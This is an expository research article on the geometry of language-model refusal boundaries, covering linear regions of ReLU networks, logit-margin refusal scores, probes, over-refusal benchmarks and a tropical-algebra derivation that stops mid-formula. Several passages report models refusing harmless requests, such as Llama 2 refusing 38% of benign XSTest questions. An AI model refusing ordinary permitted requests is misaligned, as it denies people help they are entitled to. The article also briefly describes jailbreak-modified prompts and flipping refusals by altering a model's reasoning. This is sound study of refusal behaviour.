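# Polyhedral geometry and the refusal boundary of language models

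## The question and the ideas it rests on

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer people's requests and to refuse some of them. The requests it answers and the ones it refuses can look almost alike. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions in the vocabulary of harmful ones, then edited them as little as possible to make 200 unsafe counterparts. One pair asks how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, and how to "kill a person". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, refused none of the harmless questions that, like the Python one, use a word with two meanings. It refused, at least in part, 199 of the 200 unsafe questions.

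Because the two requests get such different replies, something inside the model must differ between them. While a model processes a request, its internal state at any stage is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Some points lead to an answer and others to a refusal, and the refusal boundary is the surface between them. In certain neural networks, such a surface consists of flat pieces joined at their edges, and anyone who has the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can in principle calculate every piece. Polyhedral geometry is the mathematics of these flat-sided shapes. No published study appears to have computed the exact refusal boundary of a full language model, so the evidence comes from work on the separate steps.

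The boundary describes what a model refuses, which may not match anyone's view of what is harmful. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless XSTest questions with its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and 14% without it. Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to oversensitivity to words such as "killing", whatever the sentence means. Those rates are out of date, and Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The effect of the system prompt still matters for the geometry because the same question could land on either side of the boundary depending on the text before it.

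### From a request to a reply

A transformer, the design behind today's main chat models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and every layer adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which popularised this view of transformers, puts the stream's length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The stream's value at a given layer and position is called an activation.

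Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the current position and earlier ones. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of simple units) then works on each position separately. In the notation of Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, which leaves out some rescaling steps, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ changes in layer $l$ like this:

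$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model outputs a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It generates refusals the same way as any other reply, one token at a time.

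Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so if both requests open with "How do I kill a", the residual stream vectors for those words are identical at every layer. The vectors can differ only from "Python" and "person" onwards. Attention blocks can carry that difference forward to the end of the request, where the reply starts, and there the two requests give two different points in activation space.

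Developers train a model to refuse some requests after it has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on requests paired with the responses they want. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own responses and reinforce the ones that score well. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, write that OpenAI traditionally trained its models to learn a "refusal boundary" between full compliance and outright refusal. In their example of how abrupt the result can be, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question but flatly refused when a more suspect-sounding wording asked for the same information.

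The fine-tuning data also shape what a refusal looks like. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that most refusals in a sample of 256 examples from one safety-tuning dataset open with a refusal phrase and then give a reason. If a model learns this pattern, the logits at the start of its reply are a natural place to look for refusal. But models that refuse the same requests may compute refusal differently. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three open models and found that the method, as well as the data, affects how a model computes refusal. A boundary found for one model may therefore not describe another well.

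Current products complicate the yes-or-no picture of refusal. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI, starting with GPT-5, rewarded responses for being as helpful as its safety rules allow, so some replies now give general guidance but withhold the details. Companies also place separate classifiers around their models. OpenAI lists these classifiers and the model's trained refusals as different layers of protection, and Anthropic expects its classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some benign requests. A map of the model's refusal boundary would not account for these blocks, because they come from the classifiers rather than the model.

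### Hyperplanes, gates and linear regions

A hyperplane is the set of points $x$ where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, for some fixed vector $w$ and number $b$. In two dimensions it is a line, and in three it is a plane. In any number of dimensions it divides the space in two, with $w \cdot x + b$ positive on one side and negative on the other.

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, makes this kind of cut. It outputs $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$, which is $w \cdot x + b$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs and five such units. The first unit outputs $\max(0, x_2 - 0.7)$. When $x_2$ is below 0.7, the unit is off and contributes nothing to the network's output. Above 0.7 it is on, and it lowers the network's output in proportion to how far $x_2$ exceeds 0.7. A unit like this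 is a gate, since the sign of $w \cdot x + b$ determines whether it passes its signal on.

The five lines together divide the square of possible inputs (both between 0 and 1) into 12 pieces. Within any one piece the same gates are on throughout. One can then replace every gate by a fixed 1 or 0 and write the whole network as

$$y = v \cdot D(Wx + b) + c$$

where $W$ and $b$ now hold the weights and offsets of all five units, $v$ and $c$ belong to the output, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of those ones and zeros. With $D$ fixed, this is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. A piece of this kind is a linear region, also called a polytope, and its activation pattern, the list of which gates are on and which are off, serves as its name. Not every pattern occurs. Five gates allow 32 combinations of on and off, but five straight lines can cut a plane into at most 16 pieces, and the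 example has 12 inside the square.

A unit in the second layer receives a different affine function of the input in each first-layer region, so its cut bends where it crosses an earlier one, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes. Further layers also increase the number of regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) counts them in networks 64 units wide and five layers deep, trained on a toy dataset of points in the plane. The network trained with ordinary supervision had 9,232 regions, and the one trained with a method called self-distillation had 3,602. Those inputs had only two dimensions, while a language model's residual stream may have thousands.

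A more basic obstacle is that many language models use smooth units instead of ReLUs. Fang and Serra point out that ReLU was the most common choice of unit for some years but lost ground with the arrival of transformers. The gates in smooth units still control how strongly a signal passes, but they change gradually where a ReLU would switch abruptly. Attention isn't affine either, since it multiplies activations by weights that depend on those activations. One response, taken in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), is to replace each smooth unit with a small ReLU network that imitates it, and to require accuracy only in the regions that real text reaches. So for a transformer the flat regions are usually an approximation, and any exact boundary computed from them belongs to the approximating network.

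### The single-hyperplane alternative

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations to predict a label, here whether the model refused or answered a request. Fitting means finding one weight vector $w$ and one bias $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the activation $h$ belongs to a refused request and negative when it belongs to an answered one. For example, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trains its probe on hidden states from harmful prompts that the model refused and from harmless prompts, in equal numbers.

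Those two groups differ in harmfulness as well as in refusal, so this kind of probe could score well at predicting refusal by detecting harmful content instead. Telling the two apart would require harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, like the questions Llama 2 got wrong.

High accuracy would also not show that the probe's hyperplane is the refusal boundary. If the refused and answered activations form two well-separated clusters, many hyperplanes separate them perfectly, and the fitting procedure picks one. Where the model switches from answering to refusing depends on how the later layers process points in the gap, which the probe does not measure.

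### Three different things called polyhedral

Writers on language models use "polyhedral" and "polytope" for at least three different objects, which are easy to confuse because all three are in activation space.

The linear regions described above are one. The network's weights determine them completely, so defining them requires no labeled data and no reference to refusal.

Another is the refusal cone. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions in activation space along which movement changes how likely a model is to refuse, and found that whole families of directions have this effect. They describe such a family as an N-dimensional polyhedral cone,

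$$\left\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}$$

without the zero vector, where the $b_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length one. The members of this set are directions in which to push an activation. Nothing in the definition requires that an activation lying inside the cone leads to a refusal.

The remaining object is a safe set that researchers fit to labelled examples. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) fit a collection of linear inequalities to features drawn from a model's activations, using texts labelled safe or unsafe. They call the set of points that satisfy every inequality the Safety Polytope. Its sides come from the labels and the fitting procedure, and the labels record whether the text is safe, not whether the model refused. A follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*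 (2026), examines whether flat sides are the best choice for the safe set, whereas the regions of a ReLU network always have flat sides.

These objects may be linked, but a result about one does not apply to another without separate evidence of the link. Finding a three-dimensional refusal cone does not establish that the refusal boundary has several faces, because many directions also cross a flat boundary. Similarly, the success of a safe set with many fitted sides does not show that the model's own boundary has that many sides or lies near the fitted ones.

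### Two claims to test

The first claim is that region geometry can locate the refusal boundary. Making this precise requires a refusal score, a number computed from the model that is positive when the model refuses and negative when it complies. In a pure ReLU network, with a score that is an affine function of the outputs, the claim follows almost directly from the definitions. Inside a linear region the score has the form $a \cdot x + c$, so unless it is constant there, the boundary within that region is the part of the hyperplane $a \cdot x + c = 0$ that lies inside it, if any. Tropical algebra, which uses maxima and sums in place of sums and products, can express the pieces together compactly. The claim is much less secure for a language model because of the smooth units, the attention blocks and the number of regions.

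Even in the simplest network, region edges, where some gate switches on or off, are different from the refusal boundary, where the score changes sign. The boundary can run through the middle of a region, and changing a request can move it across any number of edges without changing the reply. We would need to measure whether edges are nonetheless more concentrated near the refusal boundary.

The second claim is that region geometry explains the boundary better than a single hyperplane does. This could be false even if the first claim is true. Someone might compute the boundary exactly and find that its pieces form a nearly flat surface in the part of activation space that real requests occupy. A linear probe could then give almost the same answer with far less work.

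Accuracy alone can't settle the second claim either. An exact boundary agrees with the model's refusal score by construction, just as running the model does, so agreement is no evidence of insight. The geometry has to be useful in some other way, for example by correctly predicting which rewordings of a request will flip the reply where a probe gets them wrong, or by tracing the flip to a manageable number of gates. Black and colleagues, who favour the polytope view, concede that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions and will need "greater predictive power to be worth the cost".

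## Choosing what to measure as refusal, and in which space

Testing either claim requires a refusal score and a space of points at which to compute it. Refusal is a property of a whole reply, but the geometric analysis requires a number that the network computes from one point, so any score it can use is a proxy for what people mean by refusal.

### Candidate refusal scores

The score closest to the everyday meaning of refusal comes from letting the model finish its reply and having a judge, usually another language model, label it. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) prefer judges to rule-based classifiers, which they consider inadequate for soft refusals and partial help. But judges don't always agree. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had two judges sort replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies,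 with a kappa of 0.62 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect).

How a study counts partial refusals can change its result. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then checked the predictions against their responses. GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama 3.1 405B (88.9% against 80.0%) when partial refusals counted as refusals. If only full refusals count, Llama was more accurate, with 79.7% against 56.8%. Judges can also count refusals that the model never made, as in *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biology research prompts that treats a reply blocked by the provider's content filter as a refusal.

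Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the share of refusals over repeated samples can show how close a request is to the boundary, which a single label can't. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four open models 20 times each, at four temperatures (the setting that controls the randomness). Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the top-scoring token, 5–12% did, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and noise from the judge.

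Subtracting one half from the share of refusals gives a score that is zero when the model refuses half the time, which is where the estimate is noisiest. With 20 independent samples and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, and halving it takes 80 samples. That is a lot of sampling if the aim is to trace a surface through thousands of points.

It's also unclear how many requests models refuse about half the time. Gondil found at most one per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and infers that the transitions are fairly sharp. But the rates came from three wordings of each request, so most could only be zero, a third, two thirds or one, and the 40–60% range would have been nearly empty however the models behaved. In Larsen's data, the most common label covered only 40–60% of the replies for 7.9% of prompts, most of which were requests for copyrighted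 text.

The logit margin is much cheaper. It compares the scores of typical refusing and complying tokens at the start of the reply, which takes one run of the model and no sampling. Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$, $R$ a set of refusing openers and $C$ a set of complying ones. Then the margin is

$$m = \max_{r \in R} z_r - \max_{c \in C} z_c$$

For a single pair of tokens, $m$ is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Taking a maximum keeps the margin piecewise linear in the logits, while summing probabilities would make it curved. Both methods require handwritten token lists, a drawback that *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out in a similar metric.

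The first token of a response may not show whether the model is refusing, since "I" begins both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be happy to". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines ten saved refusals in which "sorry" is the third token and the word that expresses the refusal, such as "cannot", is the seventh. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) calls a refusing opener "a propensity, not a guarantee" and reports a judge's label alongside it. Some refusals have no such opener. In *Refuse without Refusal*, models trained to decline by giving a reason without a refusal statement complied with harmful requests about as rarely as models trained on both the reason and the statement.

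The margin also depends on the format of the reply. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used "I" as their marker of refusal and gave Llama 3.1 8B questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When they asked for free text, the probability of "I" rose gradually from around layer 11, and rose more for questions the model usually refused. When they made the same questions multiple choice, the top token was almost always an answer letter and the probability of "I" stayed near zero. A margin between "I" and "Sure" would still be positive or negative in that format, but it would compare two tokens that the model was not going to produce.

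Scoring longer stretches of text avoids some of these errors. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed set of refusing phrases, each computed as the product of its token probabilities. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the log-probability of a whole helpful reply from that of a whole refusal. A difference of zero is hard to interpret, because each extra token can only lower a reply's log-probability and helpful replies tend to be longer. To catch refusals that come late, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tracks a margin between complying and refusing words through the response.

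Refusal is even harder to measure in models that reason before they answer, because the first token after the prompt opens the reasoning, and the refusal may depend on what follows. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this on OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B by changing the start of its reasoning. The model then refused all seven benign requests and answered six of the ten requests it normally refused. The samples are tiny, but they show that the prompt alone doesn't always determine whether the model refuses. One could compute the margin at the start of the visible reply, but the resulting boundary would hold only for the particular reasoning that came before it.

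The last candidate, the output of a linear probe, is the easiest to compute but the least suitable here. Its zero set is a hyperplane by construction, so using it as the refusal score would decide the second claim by assumption.

### Candidate spaces

People write requests in text, and the space of token sequences is discrete. Nothing lies halfway between "Python process" and "person", so there is no continuous surface for a request to cross. One can only list pairs of texts that differ by a small edit and get different replies. These pairs are good for testing a boundary, but they have no faces or edges to compute.

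Input embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts tokens, lie in a continuous space. If the model's residual stream holds 4,000 numbers per token, a 20-token request has 80,000 coordinates, and a 21-token request belongs to a different space. Almost no points in these spaces correspond to text, so a boundary there would mostly describe how the model treats inputs it will never receive.

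Activations at one layer and one position form a smaller space. To compute the score at a point $h$ in this space, one runs the model on a request $x$, replaces the residual stream vector at the chosen layer and position with $h$, leaves the other positions unchanged, and runs the remaining layers. The resulting score, $m_x(h)$, depends on $x$ as well as $h$ because later attention blocks still use the rest of the request. The same $h$ could lead to a refusal after one request and an answer after another, so each request has its own boundary in this space.

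The last position of the prompt is the most convenient one because no prompt position comes after it. Changing $h$ there leaves the values at every other position unchanged at all layers, so they enter the calculation as constants. Chat models wrap each request in a template, so the last position usually holds a template token after the user's words.

Reblitz-Richardson measured how activations spread in four open models at the position where the template gives way to the reply. The participation ratio, an effective count of the dimensions that carry the variance, was between 8 and 15 there. At positions inside the text, it was above 33 in the three models with a reported figure. Computing the boundary only in the dozen or so directions where activations vary most could miss refusal altogether, because the refusal direction (a single vector that influences refusal) was among the lowest-variance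 directions in OLMo-3, the model that Reblitz-Richardson studied most closely.

The shape of the refusal boundary depends on the layer where it is measured. Before the first layer, the vector at the last template position is the same for every request. After the last layer, many current models only divide the vector by a positive number and apply a fixed matrix. The division can't change the sign of the difference between two token scores, so the boundary between one refusing and one complying token is a single hyperplane there, and the second claim fails trivially. Any bends must come from the layers between. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal had a size of 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. A middle layer therefore seems the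 best place to start, although the right one will differ between models.

### Harmfulness is a different quantity

A boundary, like a probe, can track harmfulness instead of refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two. They took activations from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template.

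Zhao and colleagues use four groups of requests. Harmful requests that the model refused form one reference cluster, and harmless requests that it accepted form another. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, which are harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. They found that these mistakes lay nearer the cluster that matched their harmfulness at the last instruction token, but nearer the cluster that matched the model's behaviour at the last template token.

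A longer write-up of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another reading of this result. By the last template token, the model may have misjudged how harmful the request was, in which case the clusters there still reflect harmfulness. The write-up tests this causally, using a harmfulness direction computed at the instruction token and a refusal direction computed at the template token. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of only about 0.1. The test asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

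The test suggests that the two directions differ, but what the refusal direction represents is less clear. "No" is the correct answer about a harmless request, but it is also a word used to refuse. In the discussion under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the authors agreed that the refusal direction may work by eliciting refusal tokens, which could be shallower than a decision to decline.

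Later evidence is mixed. Reblitz-Richardson found that a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of such judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, an initial effect disappeared in a stricter rerun that used a random direction as a control. The same work also found that the choice of prompts can make the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly identical. In GPT-OSS-20B, their cosine similarity was 0.977 when they came from the same token and from overlapping groups of prompts.

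The distinction also affects how a developer would fix a model's mistakes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that a model may lose the information about whether a request is harmful, or may represent it correctly but fail to use it. These two failures can produce the same refusal rate but require opposite remedies.

### Borderline prompts as test points

A good test point lies near the boundary, and the matched questions in XSTest are an attempt to write such points. XSTest has ten types of harmless question and eight types of unsafe question, with 25 questions per type (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, 2026). A method can therefore be fitted on some types and tested on the others. A few labels are open to dispute. *CourtGuard* (2026) singles out questions about private and public information, where a judge may reasonably hesitate.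 Such disputes affect claims about harmfulness but not claims about the refusal boundary.

OR-Bench, another widely used set, includes borderline prompts that are harmless but resemble unsafe instructions. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 40.70% for Airavata-7B, an Indian model. These rates were almost uncorrelated with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03). Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but 4.22% of those in XSTest, so the over-refusal rate depends on the prompt set as well as the model.

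Newer sets try to avoid prompts that models may have seen in training, and *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new ones. Claude 3.5 refused about 32% of the harmless prompts, old or new, and the Qwen 3.5 models refused between 16% and 22%. GPT-4o, however, ranked third on the old prompts and ninth on the new ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) returns to matched pairs, each with a harmless and a harmful prompt built around a shared anchor. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a mean over-refusal rate of 11.9% across 72 models, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 33.5%. All of these models are older than today's leading ones.

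The most useful pairs for studying geometry are those in which the model answers one request and refuses the other. One can keep the answered request as the context and move its activation in a straight line towards the refused request's activation. If the refusal score is positive at the end of the line, the line must cross the boundary. If it isn't, the difference in replies depends on other positions, and the chosen space is too small to contain it.

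### Why good ranking does not place the boundary

Researchers often evaluate a score by its AUROC, the probability that a random example from one class scores higher than a random example from the other. For a linear probe, adding a constant to every score moves the hyperplane parallel to itself and leaves the AUROC unchanged, even if every request ends up on one side. AUROC therefore doesn't test whether a boundary's particular threshold is correct.

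In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a 2026 Dartmouth thesis, Xu collected replies from Llama 3.2 1B to harmful prompts modified to get past its refusals, and averaged the activations over the first eight tokens of each reply. Each reply's score was its distance to the five nearest refused examples minus its distance to the five nearest accepted ones. On 14 accepted and 226 refused test cases, the score reached an AUROC of 0.960.

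The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is sensitive to false alarms when one class is rare, was only 0.587. Random scores would get about 0.06, so the detector had learned something. But its accuracy at the chosen threshold was 0.883, lower than the 0.942 it would have scored by calling every reply a refusal. The reported accuracy and F1 score (0.481) imply that it caught 13 of the 14 accepted cases and raised 27 false alarms. The ranking still looks excellent because each false alarm is a small fraction of the 226 refusals.

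Xu's activations also come from the reply, after the model has begun to write "I can't" or "Sure", so some of the separation may reflect those words. According to the thesis, predicting refusal from the prompt alone is still difficult because the model has not yet committed to either response. The refusal boundary concerns this earlier stage.

Thresholds can be unreliable in larger samples too. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) predicted the log-probability of "I can't" from internal features of Llama 3.2 3B. The cutoff that best separated refused from answered harmful prompts was −27.95, a probability below one in a trillion. Its test accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the majority class. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared three ways of fitting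 a harmfulness detector. Their mean AUROCs ranged from 0.962 to 0.982, but with a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the detectors detected only 61% to 80% of harmful prompts.

### A default score and space

A reasonable default is the logit margin at the first token of the visible reply, as a function of the activation at the last template token in a middle layer, with the rest of the prompt unchanged:

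$$s_x(h) = m_x(h) - \tau$$

The constant $\tau$ corrects the threshold. It can be set by generating full replies to a reserved set of borderline prompts, having a judge label them, and choosing the value that best matches the labels. Generating at temperature zero reduces the need for several replies per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply agreed with the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 90.3% at temperature one. If the best $\tau$ is far from zero, the token lists are probably wrong. If most replies open with "I" regardless of what follows, it makes sense to include that word in the fixed text and compare the tokens after it.

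This score will count a late refusal as compliance, and may do the same with a refusal that consists only of reasons. It classifies every partial answer as either refusal or compliance. It needs new token lists for each reply format, and for reasoning models it applies to one reasoning trace at a time. These errors can be measured by generating complete replies from points on both sides of the computed surface and reporting how often the judge's label disagrees with the sign of $s_x$.

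## Deriving the exact boundary of a small ReLU network

The default score runs through attention blocks and smooth units, and neither is piecewise linear. In a pure ReLU network, anyone with the weights can derive the boundary exactly, and a network with two inputs and two gates is small enough to do by hand. Let its refusal score be

$$s(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$$

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ could measure two warning signs in a request, with negative values for reassuring evidence. Each gate outputs zero when its input is negative, so reassuring evidence on one sign can't offset a warning on the other.

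The gates switch at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the two axes divide the plane into four regions. Within each region, each ReLU outputs either its input or zero throughout, so the network computes a single affine function. The boundary in that region is where this function equals zero.

| Gates on | Region | Score | Piece of the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | $x_1 \ge 0,\ x_2 \ge 0$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | Segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
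| First only | $x_1 \ge 0,\ x_2 \le 0$ | $x_1 - 1$ | Ray $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 \le 0$ |
| Second only | $x_1 \le 0,\ x_2 \ge 0$ | $x_2 - 1$ | Ray $x_2 = 1$ with $x_1 \le 0$ |
| Neither | $x_1 \le 0,\ x_2 \le 0$ | $-1$ | None |

The pieces join end to end at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). If points on the boundary count as complied, the complied set consists of the points where $x_1 \le 1$, $x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$.

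### The formula inside one region

The same procedure works for any ReLU network. Let $\omega$ be an activation pattern, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be its diagonal matrices of ones and zeros for two hidden layers. With $W_1, b_1$ and $W_2, b_2$ as the weights and offsets of those layers, and $v$ and $c$ as those of the output, the score in region $\omega$ is $a_\omega \cdot x + b_\omega$, where

$$a_\omega^\top = v^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1, \qquad b_\omega = v^\top D_2 (W_2 D_1 b_1 + b_2) + c$$

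Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, derive the equivalent formula for any number of layers. They also prove that the region is convex. Once the pattern is fixed, the input to every gate is an affine function of $x$. Each gate that is on requires its input to be at least zero, and each gate that is off requires the opposite. These inequalities cut out a region $P_\omega$ with flat sides, and the boundary is

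$$B = \bigcup_\omega \{x \in P_\omega : a_\omega \cdot x + b_\omega = 0\}$$

The condition $x \in P_\omega$ is essential. In the example, the formula $x_1 - 1$ is zero at (1, 0.5), but that point lies in the region where both gates are on, and its score is 0.5. Occasionally $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are both zero, so the score is zero throughout the region.

One can find the pieces by using linear programming to check, for each activation pattern, whether its region contains a point with score zero. If the score is a margin between several refusing and several complying tokens, each region must first be divided according to which token of each kind has the highest logit.

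Data may produce very few of the $2^N$ possible patterns of $N$ gates. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 gates on 20,000 points in the plane, and those points produced 266 of about 4.2 million possible patterns. In two networks with ten gates each, trained on pairs of clothing categories, 8,000 images produced 78 and 23 of the 1,024 possible patterns. These counts leave out regions that contain no training data, so they don't give the size of the complete boundary.

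### Max-plus algebra

A list of pieces gives the boundary but hides how the pieces fit together. Tropical algebra puts them into one expression by redefining addition and multiplication:

$$x \oplus y = \max(x, y), \qquad x \odot y = x + y$$

Most rules of ordinary arithmetic survive. For example, $\odot$ distributes over $\oplus$, because $a + \max(b, c) = \max(a + b, a + c)$. There is no tropical subtraction, since nothing can undo a maximum, but tropical division exists and is ordinary subtraction. Raising $x$ to the power $a$ means adding $x$ to itself $a$ times, which gives $ax$. A tropical monomial is therefore an affine function, and a tropical polynomial is a maximum of affine functions:

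$$f(x) = \max_i\,(c_i + a_i \cdot x)$$

In this notation, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is the polynomial $0 \oplus x$ (Lezeau, Walker and colleagues, 2024, *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks*). Strictly speaking, a tropical polynomial has whole-number exponents, and the version with real exponents is a signomial. Trained networks have real weights, so "polynomial" here means either.

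The tropical hypersurface of $f$, written $\mathcal{T}(f)$, is the set of points where two or more terms tie for the maximum. Lezeau and colleagues use $\max(0, 1 + x, 1 + 2x)$ as one example. Its largest term is $0$ when $x < -1$, $1 + x$ when $-1 < x < 0$, and $1 + 2x$ when $x > 0$. The hypersurface consists of the points $-1$ and $0$, where the graph has kinks. With two inputs, the kinks form lines, rays and segments. Some terms are redundant. For example, deleting the middle term of $\max(0, x, 2x)$ doesn't change the function.

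Expanding the two ReLUs of the example gives

$$\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) = \max(0,\ x_1,\ x_2,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

The network refuses when this maximum exceeds 1 and complies when all four terms are at most 1. The first term is always below 1, so the other three give the three inequalities that define the complied set, without requiring a list of regions.

### Why every ReLU network is a difference of two maxima

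A tropical polynomial is convex, meaning that its graph only bends upwards. The graph of a network with a negative output weight can bend downwards, so a single tropical polynomial can't represent every network. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) prove in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* that the output of a ReLU network of any depth equals $f - g$, where $f$ and $g$ are tropical polynomials.

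The proof goes up through the layers. At the bottom, each input $x_j$ is already a difference, $x_j - 0$. Now suppose that the outputs of some layer have the form $F - G$, where $F$ and $G$ are vectors with one tropical polynomial for each unit. The next layer multiplies them by a weight matrix $A$ and adds offsets $b$. Negative weights are an obstacle, because multiplying a maximum by a negative number turns it into a minimum. The remedy is to write $A = A_+ - A_-$, where neither matrix has a negative entry, and to collect the terms with a minus sign separately:

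$$A(F - G) + b = \underbrace{(A_+F + A_-G + b)}_{H} - \underbrace{(A_+G + A_-F)}_{G'}$$

Applying the ReLU then gives

$$\max(H - G',\, 0) = \max(H, G') - G'$$

This is again a difference, with $\max(H, G')$ in place of $F$ and $G'$ in place of $G$. For instance, $\text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ becomes $\max(1, x) - x$. The output layer has no ReLU, so its output is $H - G'$.

It remains to check that $H$, $G'$ and $\max(H, G')$ are tropical polynomials. Multiplying a maximum of affine functions by a non-negative number gives another one, and so does taking the larger of two. For sums, one adds every term of the first maximum to every term of the second:

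$$\max_i \alpha_i + \max_j \beta_j = \max_{i,j}\,(\alpha_i + \beta_j)$$

Zhang and colleagues work mainly with whole-number weights, which keeps them within standard tropical geometry, but they show that the same recurrence holds for real weights. The expressions become so long because the sum rule turns two maxima with two terms each into one maximum with four terms, and every layer adds many maxima together.

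### What the difference implies about the boundary

Proposition 6.1 of Zhang and colleagues concerns a network $f - g$ that assigns one class when its output exceeds a threshold $c$ and the other class when it doesn't. The example has this form, with $f = \max(0, x_1, x_2, x_1 + x_2)$, $g = 0$ and $c = 1$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that there are at most as many connected refused regions as $f$ has linear pieces, and at most as many connected complied regions as $g$ has. They note that on any linear piece of $f$, the function $f - g$ is concave, so the points above the threshold form a convex set. The same bound follows from writing out the condition for refusal. The network refuses when $f > g + c$, which happens exactly when some term of $f$ exceeds every term of $g + c$. For each term of $f$, these inequalities define a convex set, which is connected. The refused set is the union of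 these convex sets, and sets that overlap merge into one region.

In the example, the refused set is the union of three half-planes, $x_1 > 1$, $x_2 > 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. These overlap, so they form one refused region even though $f$ has four linear pieces. Because $g$ has a single piece, the complied set is convex, and therefore connected.

That guarantee no longer holds if one output weight changes sign. For $\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$, the points (1, −2) and (3, 2) both have score 0, but their midpoint, (2, 0), has score 1. The complied set is no longer convex, so no single list of linear inequalities that must all hold can describe it.

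The other part of the proposition locates the boundary:

$$B \subseteq \mathcal{T}(\max(f,\, g + c))$$

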